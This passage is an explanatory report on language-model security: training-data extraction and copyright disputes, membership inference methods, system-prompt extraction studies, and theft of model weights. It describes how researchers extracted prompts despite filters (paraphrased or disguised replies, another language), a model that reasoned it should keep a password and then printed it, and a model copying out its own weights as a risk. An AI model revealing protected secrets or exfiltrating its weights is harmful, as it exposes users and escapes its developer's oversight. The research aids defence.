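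Prompting a model with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to see if it continues them measures how much of the novel it has memorised, which matters to copyright owners. It doesn't reveal a secret, since someone who can supply the passages can presumably read the book. A reader who used the free sample of a new novel to get the remaining chapters from a model would be closer to an attacker, because the publisher wants people to pay for those chapters. A publisher that entered the same sample to find out whether a developer had copied the book would be protecting its own asset.

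### Extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish *extraction*, which a user does, from *regurgitation*, which a model does. A user extracts training data by intentionally getting a model to produce an exact or nearly exact copy of it. A model regurgitates training data whenever it produces such a copy, whatever the user intended. Every extraction therefore involves regurgitation, and a model can regurgitate only text it has memorised.

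A model may also contain memorised text that its users never see. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans of many books but shows searchers only snippets and withholds one page in ten altogether. Similarly, a developer can block certain requests, train a model to refuse them, or filter its answers, but the memorised text will still be in the weights.

Their use of "extraction" differs from the technical definition of extractable memorisation, which depends on whether the person writing the prompt has access to the training set. Intent is closer to what the definition of an attack requires, but intent alone doesn't make something an attack.

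| Case | In Cooper and Grimmelmann's terms | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries to get other students' messages out of the tutoring chatbot, and succeeds | Extraction | Yes |
| The provider's engineer enters half a transcript to see whether the model can complete it | Extraction | No, because the provider authorised the test |
| A student asks about factorising, and the answer includes another student's message | Regurgitation without extraction | No, but it exposes the other student just as much |
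| A reporter enters half of an article to find out whether the model memorised it | Extraction | The reporter and the developer may disagree |

OpenAI's accusation that the *Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT concerned a case like the last one. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's copyright claim by saying that one could find the day's lead article in a toothpick by measuring it the right way and translating the result into English. On this view, the person who constructs the prompt does the copying.

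Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that adversarial users don't cause memorisation, since no prompt can extract a photograph that the model never learned from. A program that repeats its input can "produce" any article, but only because the user has supplied it, and the same is true of the toothpick. ChatGPT, however, continued the newspaper's articles with text that was not in the prompts, so that text could only have come from what the model had learned in training.

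This is a good answer to the toothpick argument, but the prompt still matters because it brought out the text that training had put into the model. An attacker who extracts a student's message is responsible for extracting it, even if the provider should never have trained on the message.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out that a card processor that loses customers' financial data can't excuse itself by saying the thief used the system in an unusual way. They say that whether AI companies should have a similar duty is a policy question that depends on costs and benefits.

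It is harder to tell how often models regurgitate training data to people who aren't looking for it. Anthropic has argued in court that "normal people" would not ask an advanced AI for song lyrics, which they can find more easily on the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat this as an empirical claim, and note that most of the data needed to test it belongs to the companies. In the experiments with Wikipedia snippets, which give a rough indication, GPT-3.5 reproduced a long passage in about three of 1,000 outputs before fine-tuning, and GPT-4 in about ten. But people rarely send a chatbot five random tokens from an encyclopaedia, so the rates in everyday use could be quite different.

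Users also sometimes want a model to regurgitate its training data. ChatGPT has memorised alphabetical lists of countries and the text of common software licences, and a user who asks for one of these wants an exact copy.

### Is the model itself a copy?

American copyright law defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work fits this definition, as a disc containing a film does. They don't conclude that every such model infringes copyright. The work may be out of copyright, the developer may have a licence, or the copying may count as fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

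Haviv and colleagues object that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for copyright infringement, so finding it in a model does not settle the legal question. A model may memorise a phone number, which nobody can copyright. It may also draw a recognisable Super Mario in a new scene, which could infringe copyright even though no such picture was in the training data.

They also object to treating a successful extraction as proof that the model contains a copy. A PDF counts as a copy because ordinary software can open it. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains the same information, but arguably isn't a copy. Extraction is less reliable than opening a file, and it often depends on the user's effort and prior knowledge, such as knowing the work's opening paragraphs. Haviv and colleagues compare it to using specialised techniques to recover a deleted file from a hard drive.

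The comparison works better for some extractions than for others. A user who supplies several paragraphs of an article contributes a good deal of information, while one who gets a complete poem by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word contributes almost none. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, the model almost never completed emails that weren't in its training data, even when given their true beginnings, so prior knowledge isn't enough by itself. This is strong evidence that the memorised text is in the model in some form, but whether that form is a "copy" is a legal question that the experiments can't settle.

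Courts have reached different answers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music-rights society, a court in Munich accepted that a model can itself be a copy of works in its training data. Haviv and colleagues cite the ruling as an example of a court relying heavily on computer science research. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which concerned an image generator, Getty had reproduced its own trademark using prompts that closely imitated the wording of its real captions. The court recognised that an extraction proves less when it depends on outside information.

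If the Munich court is right, the copying happened before any user typed a prompt, and a developer can't avoid responsibility for it by calling the user an adversary. Haviv and colleagues would look instead at the model's outputs, where the user's role matters more. They cite American cases in which courts asked who had chosen to make a copy, the customer who pressed the button or the company whose machine made it.

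A student whose private message leaks loses privacy whether or not the model legally contains a copy of the message, and whether or not the message is original enough for copyright. Song lyrics, by contrast, are protected by copyright even though anyone can look them up. A filter on the chatbot's answers could keep both the message and the lyrics from users, but on the Munich court's view, a copy of the lyrics would still be in the weights.

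## What does membership inference reveal, and who would use it?

Membership inference reveals only whether a model's training data included a particular item. The person running the test already has the item, perhaps a medical record or a novel, so the test doesn't recover any text, unlike training-data extraction. It can still expose a secret if the item's presence in a particular collection was confidential.

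### A coin toss and a guess

Researchers usually define the problem as a game. Suppose the provider of the tutoring chatbot tosses a coin and adds one student's transcript to the training data only if the coin lands heads. An adversary who has a copy of the transcript then examines the finished model and guesses whether the transcript was added. Random guessing would be right half the time, so only a higher success rate shows that the model leaks information about what it was trained on.

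In the formal version of the game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the coin decides whether the adversary receives an item from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The game is fair only if both kinds of item come from the same source. If every transcript outside the training set came from a later school year, the adversary could win by reading the dates.

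The simplest strategy relies on the model's loss, which for a text of T tokens is

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the adversary guesses that the item was included if its loss falls below some threshold. This takes more than an ordinary chat window, because the adversary needs the probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights, and some paid services return them.

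A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A model may have a low loss on a licence agreement it never trained on, because the agreement is made of stock phrases. It may also have a high loss on a transcript from its training data that is full of spelling mistakes. One correction that takes little compute is to divide the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since predictable text compresses well. Another is to subtract the loss of a second language model, called a reference model, on the same text.

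In the stronger tests, the attacker trains models to compare with the target. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues built "shadow models" that imitated the target in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Because they had chosen each shadow model's training data, they could train another program to recognise how a model's outputs differ between items it was trained on and items it was not. The method reached a median accuracy of 94% against classifiers that Google's service had trained on shopping records, and 74% against those trained by Amazon's. It was over 70% accurate against a classifier trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

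Carlini and colleagues refined the comparison for each item. Their likelihood-ratio attack trains many reference models, some with the item and some without, and records the loss that each has on it. It then calculates

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p\big(\ell(x)\mid \text{trained with } x\big)}{p\big(\ell(x)\mid \text{trained without } x\big)}$$

for the loss observed in the target model. Suppose a transcript's loss is usually about 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.3 in models that did not. A loss of 2.05 in the target then suggests that the transcript was included. For a simpler transcript, 2.05 might be typical of models that never trained on it.

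### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless.

In one experiment, the simple loss test had this problem on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. Most of its success came from recognising pictures that were not in the training set.

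"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the share of members that a test catches (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a very small share of non-members (a very low false-positive rate). By this measure, the paper's likelihood-ratio attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be far too high if few of the documents tested are members. If 1% of 1,000,000 documents were in the training data, a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,000 members and 9,900 non-members.

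| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-members | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

Only 1,000 of the 10,900 flagged documents are members, so about 9% of the positive results are right. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of positives that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

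where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. In an experiment with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same test would be right about 91% of its positives. To reach even 50% in the example, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of non-members.

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticises papers on membership inference, including work on hospital data, for warning of severe privacy risks while ignoring this effect. It points out that most candidates are non-members in almost any realistic setting. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) recalculated published results on the assumption that 10% of candidates were members. In only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, at least 95% of the candidates identified as members were in fact members.

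However, a positive result can leak information even when it is probably wrong. In the example, it raises the probability of membership from 1% to 9%. An insurer might find that worth knowing about an applicant, but no court should accept it as proof.

### Do the tests work on language models?

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Apart from computer code, no kind of text gave an AUC above 0.6, even with a model of 12 billion parameters.

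They suggest two explanations. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text and usually pass through them about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents outside the training set also share many phrases with those in it, because people reuse common wording and quotations, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. On average, over 30% of the seven-word runs in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared in it.

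Earlier papers had reported much better results, often by using old articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, the AUC of their best attack on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The same attack scored higher because newer articles contain new names and events, which let it partly separate the groups by date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods with no access to the model can beat published attacks on such benchmarks. The paper builds its own tests from models whose developers have released both the training data and intermediate versions.

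The poor results might still have been due to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters, to run the likelihood-ratio attack at scale. The attack beat guessing, but when they trained each model for one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Repeating the data made members easier to detect. For one smaller model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

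Of the 1,000 items that the attack scored highest against one model, 713 were members of its training data. About half of all the candidates were members, so the attack did only modestly better than chance. If only 1% of candidates had been members, fewer than 3% of the flagged items would have been members at the same error rates. Hayes and colleagues also could not realistically extract any of the 713, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore succeed on a text that the model is unlikely to reproduce.

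An attacker who is extracting text can use these tests for a different purpose, to pick out the real continuation when the model may produce several plausible ones. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a model the first halves of 1,000 passages from its training data and collected 20 candidate endings for each. Choosing the ending that was most likely under the model gave the exact original for 50.8% of the passages, and the best membership test raised this only to 51.0%.

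Membership tests helped somewhat more with deciding whether to trust the chosen ending. When Al Sahili and colleagues set the threshold to accept 5% of the wrong endings, plain likelihood accepted 37% of the correct ones and the best membership test accepted 41%. After they fine-tuned two small models on emails containing phone numbers, plain likelihood also distinguished correctly extracted numbers from invented ones well, with an AUC of about 0.91. Someone stealing phone numbers from a fine-tuned model may therefore need only the model's own probabilities to judge which numbers are correct.

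### The game with real coins

In October 2026, a group in Stockholm ran the membership game on part of a real training run (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*). They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document in each pair to insert. They used the institute's released model as the reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions.

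No real adversary would have a reference model so similar to the target. Even with that advantage, comparing the two models' losses on documents inserted once identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, although the AUC was 0.77. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source of documents identified 31.4%. Without any reference model, the attacks did little better than guessing.

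Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues used as controls and never inserted into the training data also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This general improvement was larger than the extra improvement from inserting a particular paper. Without the controls, someone comparing the two models could easily have mistaken the effect of similar papers for evidence of membership.

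Detection was much easier when a document appeared repeatedly in the training data or the tester had a whole collection to check. The test identified most papers in the training data at a 1% false-positive rate once they had appeared there somewhere between four and eight times. A statistical test on 13 matched pairs had an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with thousands of articles can therefore detect training on its material more easily than a patient with one record, provided it can find suitable articles that the developer did not use.

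Membership inference is not much more effective on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using carefully matched members and non-members. The best average AUC was 0.68, and the simple correction for file compression did as well as any more elaborate method. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-built sets of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else, and the number of times each item appeared in training did not explain the difference.

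Shi and colleagues also repeated their tests without matching the groups by date, quality and vocabulary. The AUC rose for some attacks and fell for others, by as much as 0.42. A badly built benchmark can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

### Who wants to know?

In the hospital case, the adversary is prying into someone's medical history. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on the records of patients with a certain disease. An employer might know many details of an applicant's record but not the diagnosis, and learning that the record was in the training data would reveal it. The security goal here is to protect the patient. A false positive could also lead the employer to reject a healthy applicant.

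Membership would reveal much less about a public web page in a general chatbot's training data. For the tutoring chatbot, what it reveals would depend on how the provider chose the transcripts. If the provider trained a version only on lessons with students who had failed an exam, showing that a transcript was included would reveal that the student had failed.

*AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of risks, warns that a company could use membership inference tests to learn how a competitor's model was trained and then copy it. A developer can also test its own model for leaks before release, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes as playing both sides of the game.

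A novelist who tests whether a model was trained on their book is in the same position as the textbook publisher who probes the tutoring chatbot. The novelist is an adversary only if the security goal is to keep the developer's sources secret. The technical literature calls the procedure a "membership inference attack" whatever the goal, though the novelist may have a better claim to the answer than the developer has to secrecy.

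The novelist also needs stronger evidence than the snooping employer, who only has to convince themselves. A novelist who sues has to convince a judge, and the developer will pay experts to dispute the evidence.

### Can a test prove that a model trained on a book?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a court should not accept a membership test on ordinary text as proof that a developer trained a model on, say, a particular book. The court would need to know the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result for a developer who had not used the book. To define that rate, they imagine that the developer collects its data, including the book, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the book before training. The rate is then the probability of a positive result if the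 developer deletes it.

Measuring this rate would require training models on the same data without the book. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and could seldom afford to repeat the training. Testing the finished model on other books does not give the same rate, because this particular model might behave unusually on the book in question.

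Researchers have looked for substitutes. Books published after the model was trained cannot be in its training data, but their dates alone may distinguish them from books that are. Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this problem, but the developer may have copied the source a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the data.

An author could also test whether a model predicts the published book better than unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version better, because its training data would include the name in reviews, news stories and fan sites. The test would wrongly indicate that the model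 had trained on the novels.

The experiment by Banaei and colleagues does not remove this objection. A publisher could imitate the experiment by writing pairs of similar articles and publishing one from each pair at random. But other sites might quote the published articles, and a model could learn from the quotations without training on the originals. The publisher would also need a good reference model, which is hard to obtain if the developer keeps its methods secret.

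Similar texts can make membership inference unreliable as evidence in court, even when neither text quotes the other. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They describe how an accused company could show these errors to a judge to discredit an auditor. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score cannot prove an individual copyright or licensing claim, because it may come from a near-copy of the work.

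A developer could also make a true claim harder to prove by training on paraphrases. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) used other language models to paraphrase texts before training on them. Membership tests on the original texts became much weaker, although the paraphrases kept the meaning. Ertan and colleagues conclude that the tests are not sufficient evidence by themselves, which leaves room for using them alongside other evidence.

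Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the code of a web page, where readers won't see it. Later, it ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the page, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it comes among the first k of the N possible numbers is therefore at most

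$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If the canary number comes among the first 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Nobody has to train another model, because the newspaper chose the number at random and knows all the alternatives. The number must also not affect what other people write, so it should be meaningless and hidden. However, a developer that strips hidden text from web pages would remove the canary, perhaps without knowing it was there.

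A watermark spreads the random signal through the text itself. The owner uses a secret key to favour some words over others, and later checks whether the model favours the same words. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a version that needs only query access and has a proven limit on false positives. The method reliably detected marked datasets that had been used for fine-tuning, even when the text had been lightly edited.

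Neither method helps a novelist whose unmarked book came out in 1998. The only other proof Zhang and colleagues accept is extracting a long passage of the book from the model, which is very unlikely to produce one by chance. But Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that many books could be in the training data without being extractable. The developer's records may be more useful than any test. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a dispute over training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

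## Is reading a hidden system prompt a security breach?

Reading a chatbot's system prompt may be harmless or may expose customers' records, depending on what the developer wrote in it. Prompt extraction means querying a model to make it repeat its system prompt, or to learn enough to reconstruct it. Unlike training data, the system prompt doesn't have to be stored in the model's weights to be extracted, because it is part of the model's input in every conversation.

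### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A basic system prompt gives the model a role and a tone, while a longer one can resemble a small program. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were about 100 tokens long and described a persona. The most complex came from real services, and some ran to about 4,000 tokens, with output formats, tools, step-by-step logic and safety rules. In one example, a warehouse chatbot can check stock, forecast demand and place orders. When fewer than ten units of a product remain, it must check the forecast and reorder if demand is high.

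The service places the system prompt ahead of the user's message, and the model processes both as one sequence of tokens. Many models receive special markers that show where the developer's text ends and the user's begins. But a model has to read its instructions to follow them, and it can copy them into an answer just as it can quote a paragraph a user asks it to proofread. Training a model not to do this makes disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

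### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, assumed an adversary who can send about 100 queries, each in a new conversation, and sees only the text of the replies. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

A model asked for its instructions may make some up. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing several replies, since a real prompt tends to come back in much the same form each time, while invented ones tend to vary. Using 16,000 replies for which they knew the true prompt, they trained a small language model to estimate how much of the prompt a reply contained, given the other replies. The attack's final guess was the reply with the highest estimate, and it was usually right when that estimate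 was at least 90%.

They defined success in two ways. Under the strict definition, the guess g had to contain every sentence of the true prompt p exactly. Under the looser one, it had to satisfy

$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}\ge 0.9$$

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt and LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. They tested 11 models on 853 prompts from three public collections. The table gives averages across the collections for five of the models.

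| Model | Every sentence exact | At least 90% of tokens | At least 90% of tokens, despite a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 69.0% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% | Not tested |

The filter withheld any reply that shared a run of five tokens with the prompt. It completely stopped the original attack on the three models tested, including GPT-4. The researchers then asked other models to disguise the text in an easily reversible way, and the last column shows the results. Alpaca-7B, a small model, could not follow the request well enough to leak anything useful, but the largest model usually could. This kind of filter may therefore protect less as models improve.

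These prompts were fairly short, and nothing instructed the models to keep them secret. Zhang and colleagues also tried real products. Microsoft had instructed Bing Chat to refuse to discuss its instructions, but it revealed them in Japanese. They could compare the prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with a version that was already public. Their extractions in several languages all lacked the same three sentences and contained the same extra one, which suggests that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

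### Newer models and longer prompts

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used an AI agent to extract hidden system prompts. The agent had 28 extraction techniques and 20 attempts per model, and it favoured techniques that had worked while still trying those it had used less. The paper reports success on all 41 models, 33 of them with a single direct request.

"Success" here means that a model's replies closely agreed with one another, which is weaker evidence than a match with the true prompt. Replies can agree and still be wrong, as when six models consistently named the wrong company as their developer. About two thirds of the extractions contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines. Only one model, Grok, gave its prompt word for word, and its developer, xAI, had already published it.

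Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt to reveal, because Zheng and colleagues reached them through a service that connects to the providers' APIs. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts for its Claude apps do not apply to its API. A model without a system prompt can still describe how it usually behaves, because it learned that behaviour in training.

The tests with known prompts are more informative. They used four models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The extracted prompts were scored on how close they were in meaning to the real ones, with 1 for identical texts, and averaged 0.72 with no defence. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this to 0.68, and adding a detailed description of the extraction techniques lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction made the result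 slightly worse for the defender. Two texts on the same subject can score well without sharing any details, so a score of 0.59 doesn't mean that the attacker got 59% of the prompt.

Li and colleagues show that such scores can mislead badly. In their example, an instruction tells an agent to access a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A false version, in which the agent must refuse each of these tasks, scored 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, while a correct version in a different format scored 27. The false version keeps about 95% of the original words in order, so it would also pass the looser test that Zhang and colleagues used.

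Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many of a prompt's key terms an attack recovered. Their own method, which reconstructs the prompt one section at a time, recovered an average of 31% from GPT-4o, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. Results varied widely. The new method recovered all the key terms of the warehouse prompt but also invented duties, such as considering the reliability of suppliers. An older attack worked less well on longer prompts and when the service hid the model's reasoning, which rivals may want for training their own models.

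The high success rates from 2023 therefore don't apply to long prompts on newer systems. But a single correct line may be enough for an attacker if it contains something valuable.

### Reasons to keep a prompt secret

NIST (2025) lists extracting the system prompt among attacks that invade privacy. Its definition of a privacy compromise covers unauthorised access to "restricted or proprietary information" in an AI system. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), from the German security agency BSI, has a similarly broad definition of an attacker, which includes anyone who deliberately tries to gain access to a system to obtain information "not intended for them".

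Many products consist of another company's model and a carefully written prompt, which gives their makers a commercial reason to keep the prompt secret. A rival that had the prompt and knew which model to use could reproduce much of the product. Zhang and colleagues built 60 test services on six models, then gave each model the extracted prompt and checked which one behaved most like the service. This identified the right model 72% of the time. NIST also points out that a good prompt may draw on considerable expertise.

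Secrecy may also make other attacks harder. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that permits detailed answers in an educational context. Someone who has read it knows to claim an educational purpose. Li and colleagues tried to measure this effect and found that prompt injections against a chatbot succeeded at least 6.7 percentage points more often when they included an extracted prompt. But these injections were also worded differently, which may account for some of the gain. The injections only made the chatbot print a set sentence, which is much less serious than theft.

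The lawsuit in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused its rival Pathway of trying to extract its instructions also raised the question of whether a prompt can be a trade secret. The complaint, as JD Supra quotes it, called the prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset". Pathway replied that sending questions through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting in the suit. Trade-secret law generally protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which would be difficult to show for a prompt that a chatbot recites to anyone who asks.

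### Reasons not to rely on secrecy

OWASP, a security organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a different view. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, people can work out many of the rules by using the system and watching what it refuses. On this view, a leak exposes an existing flaw, such as a password stored in the prompt or a permission that only the model enforces.

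OWASP doesn't apply this view quite consistently. One of its examples is a bank whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP says the bank should keep this figure confidential because attackers could use it to exceed the limit. But if the bank's payment software enforces the limit, knowing the figure doesn't help anyone exceed it. If only the chatbot enforces it, the bank has a serious problem even if the prompt stays secret.

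Some developers publish their prompts. xAI has released Grok's, and Anthropic publishes the core prompt for its Claude apps, though only one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, disclosed nearly 7,000 tokens of instructions when Zheng and colleagues asked for them. They checked part of the extracted text against text that others had recovered from the software package that users install. Anyone can download that package, so the prompt inside it was never well hidden.

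0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, rates prompt extraction as low in severity, partly because developers do not always consider the prompt confidential. It rates disclosure of a model's weights as "severe". These ratings are general, and extracting a particular prompt could do much more damage than its category suggests.

Secrecy can also serve the company at its users' expense. If the tutoring company told its chatbot to steer struggling students towards expensive extra lessons, it would have a commercial reason to hide the instruction. A parent who extracted the instruction would be the company's adversary but would be acting in the student's interest.

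A developer can accept both NIST's classification and OWASP's advice, because NIST describes what an attacker may be trying to obtain and OWASP tells developers what not to rely on for security. Similarly, an army that followed Kerckhoffs's principle wouldn't rely on keeping its cipher design secret, but it could still punish a spy for stealing the design.

### Style rules and a password

Suppose the tutoring chatbot's prompt contains instructions to keep replies under 100 words, use metric units and end each reply with a question, and a student gets the model to repeat them. The student could have learned nearly all of this by doing algebra with the chatbot for ten minutes, and the company can keep using the prompt unchanged. The student has carried out an attack, in the sense of deliberately violating a security goal, only if the company had asked for the prompt to stay secret, and even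 then the loss is close to zero.

Now suppose the company adds a line with the password to a database of every student's marks, so that the chatbot can look them up. The student sends the same message and receives the password along with the style rules. This is a breach even if the student never uses the password, because the company can no longer be sure who has it and must replace it. The other students are at risk, because the password protects their marks, although it may be useless to the student if the database accepts connections only from the company's own servers. Logging in to the database would be a further violation and a much clearer case of unauthorised access.

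The student may not have known there was a password to find. In that case the student did not intend to violate the privacy of the marks, so the disclosure is an accident with respect to that security goal. The company still has a breach to deal with, and it may not be able to tell from its log of the conversation what the student was after.

### Whose mistake was the password?

By OWASP's reasoning, the company's original mistake was putting the password in the prompt. The password is easy to replace, which meets one of the two tests that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret, but it fails the other because an adversary can extract it by querying the system. Having the password in the prompt is a vulnerability even if nobody exploits it, and the chatbot might print it for a student who innocently asks what the chatbot can do.

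Newer models don't reliably keep the secrets a company puts in their system prompts. OpenAI (2025) hid passwords in system prompts and tried to extract them. Its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all had perfect scores on one set of attempts. But in another, Claude Opus 4 recognised the trick, reasoned that it should not reveal the password, and then printed it. Progress between models is also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main did worse on a group of tests that includes extracting a secret from the system prompt.

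A password has to leak only once, so even a very good score leaves room for a patient attacker. OpenAI reports a score of 0.99 for GPT-5 Mini on Gandalf, a password-guarding test. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who keeps sending the same failed request may never succeed, but an attacker can change tactics after each failure.

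The provider bears some responsibility if it told the company that the model would keep its instructions private. A student who set out to get the password is also responsible for taking it, even if the company left it easy to find. But only the company could have removed the risk easily. Its software could have logged in to the database with a password that the model never received, and given the model only the marks of the student who was signed in. Anyone who extracted the model's entire input would then have found some style rules and their own marks.

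## How can a model's weights be stolen?

A thief can get a model's weights by copying the files that contain them or by inferring them from the model's answers. Copying the files yields the whole model but requires getting into the developer's systems. Inferring the weights requires only query access, but researchers who tried it on commercial language models recovered just one layer.

### Why a stolen copy matters so much

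A company can replace a leaked password or cancel a stolen account key. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but they never reached the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

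A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like. The developer can't see what the thief asks it, correct flaws in the copy or withdraw it. Any separate filters stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can remove the model's trained refusals with further training. The thief can also search the model for memorised training data with unlimited queries, which may harm people such as a student whose private message was in that data.

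*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of large investments in data, computing and research. A thief gets the weights without making those investments, although a stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models are available this way. Downloading such a model violates no security goal, even though another company's weights might be its most closely guarded secret.

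Weights are also much larger than most secrets. A password fits in one line of a chatbot's answer, but a leading model's weights can take up several terabytes. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying two terabytes would take about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the company much longer to notice. A thief could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, but it would still be large. The limit also applies if a model tries to copy out its own weights, a possibility the company considers in its risk reports.

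### RAND's attackers and security levels

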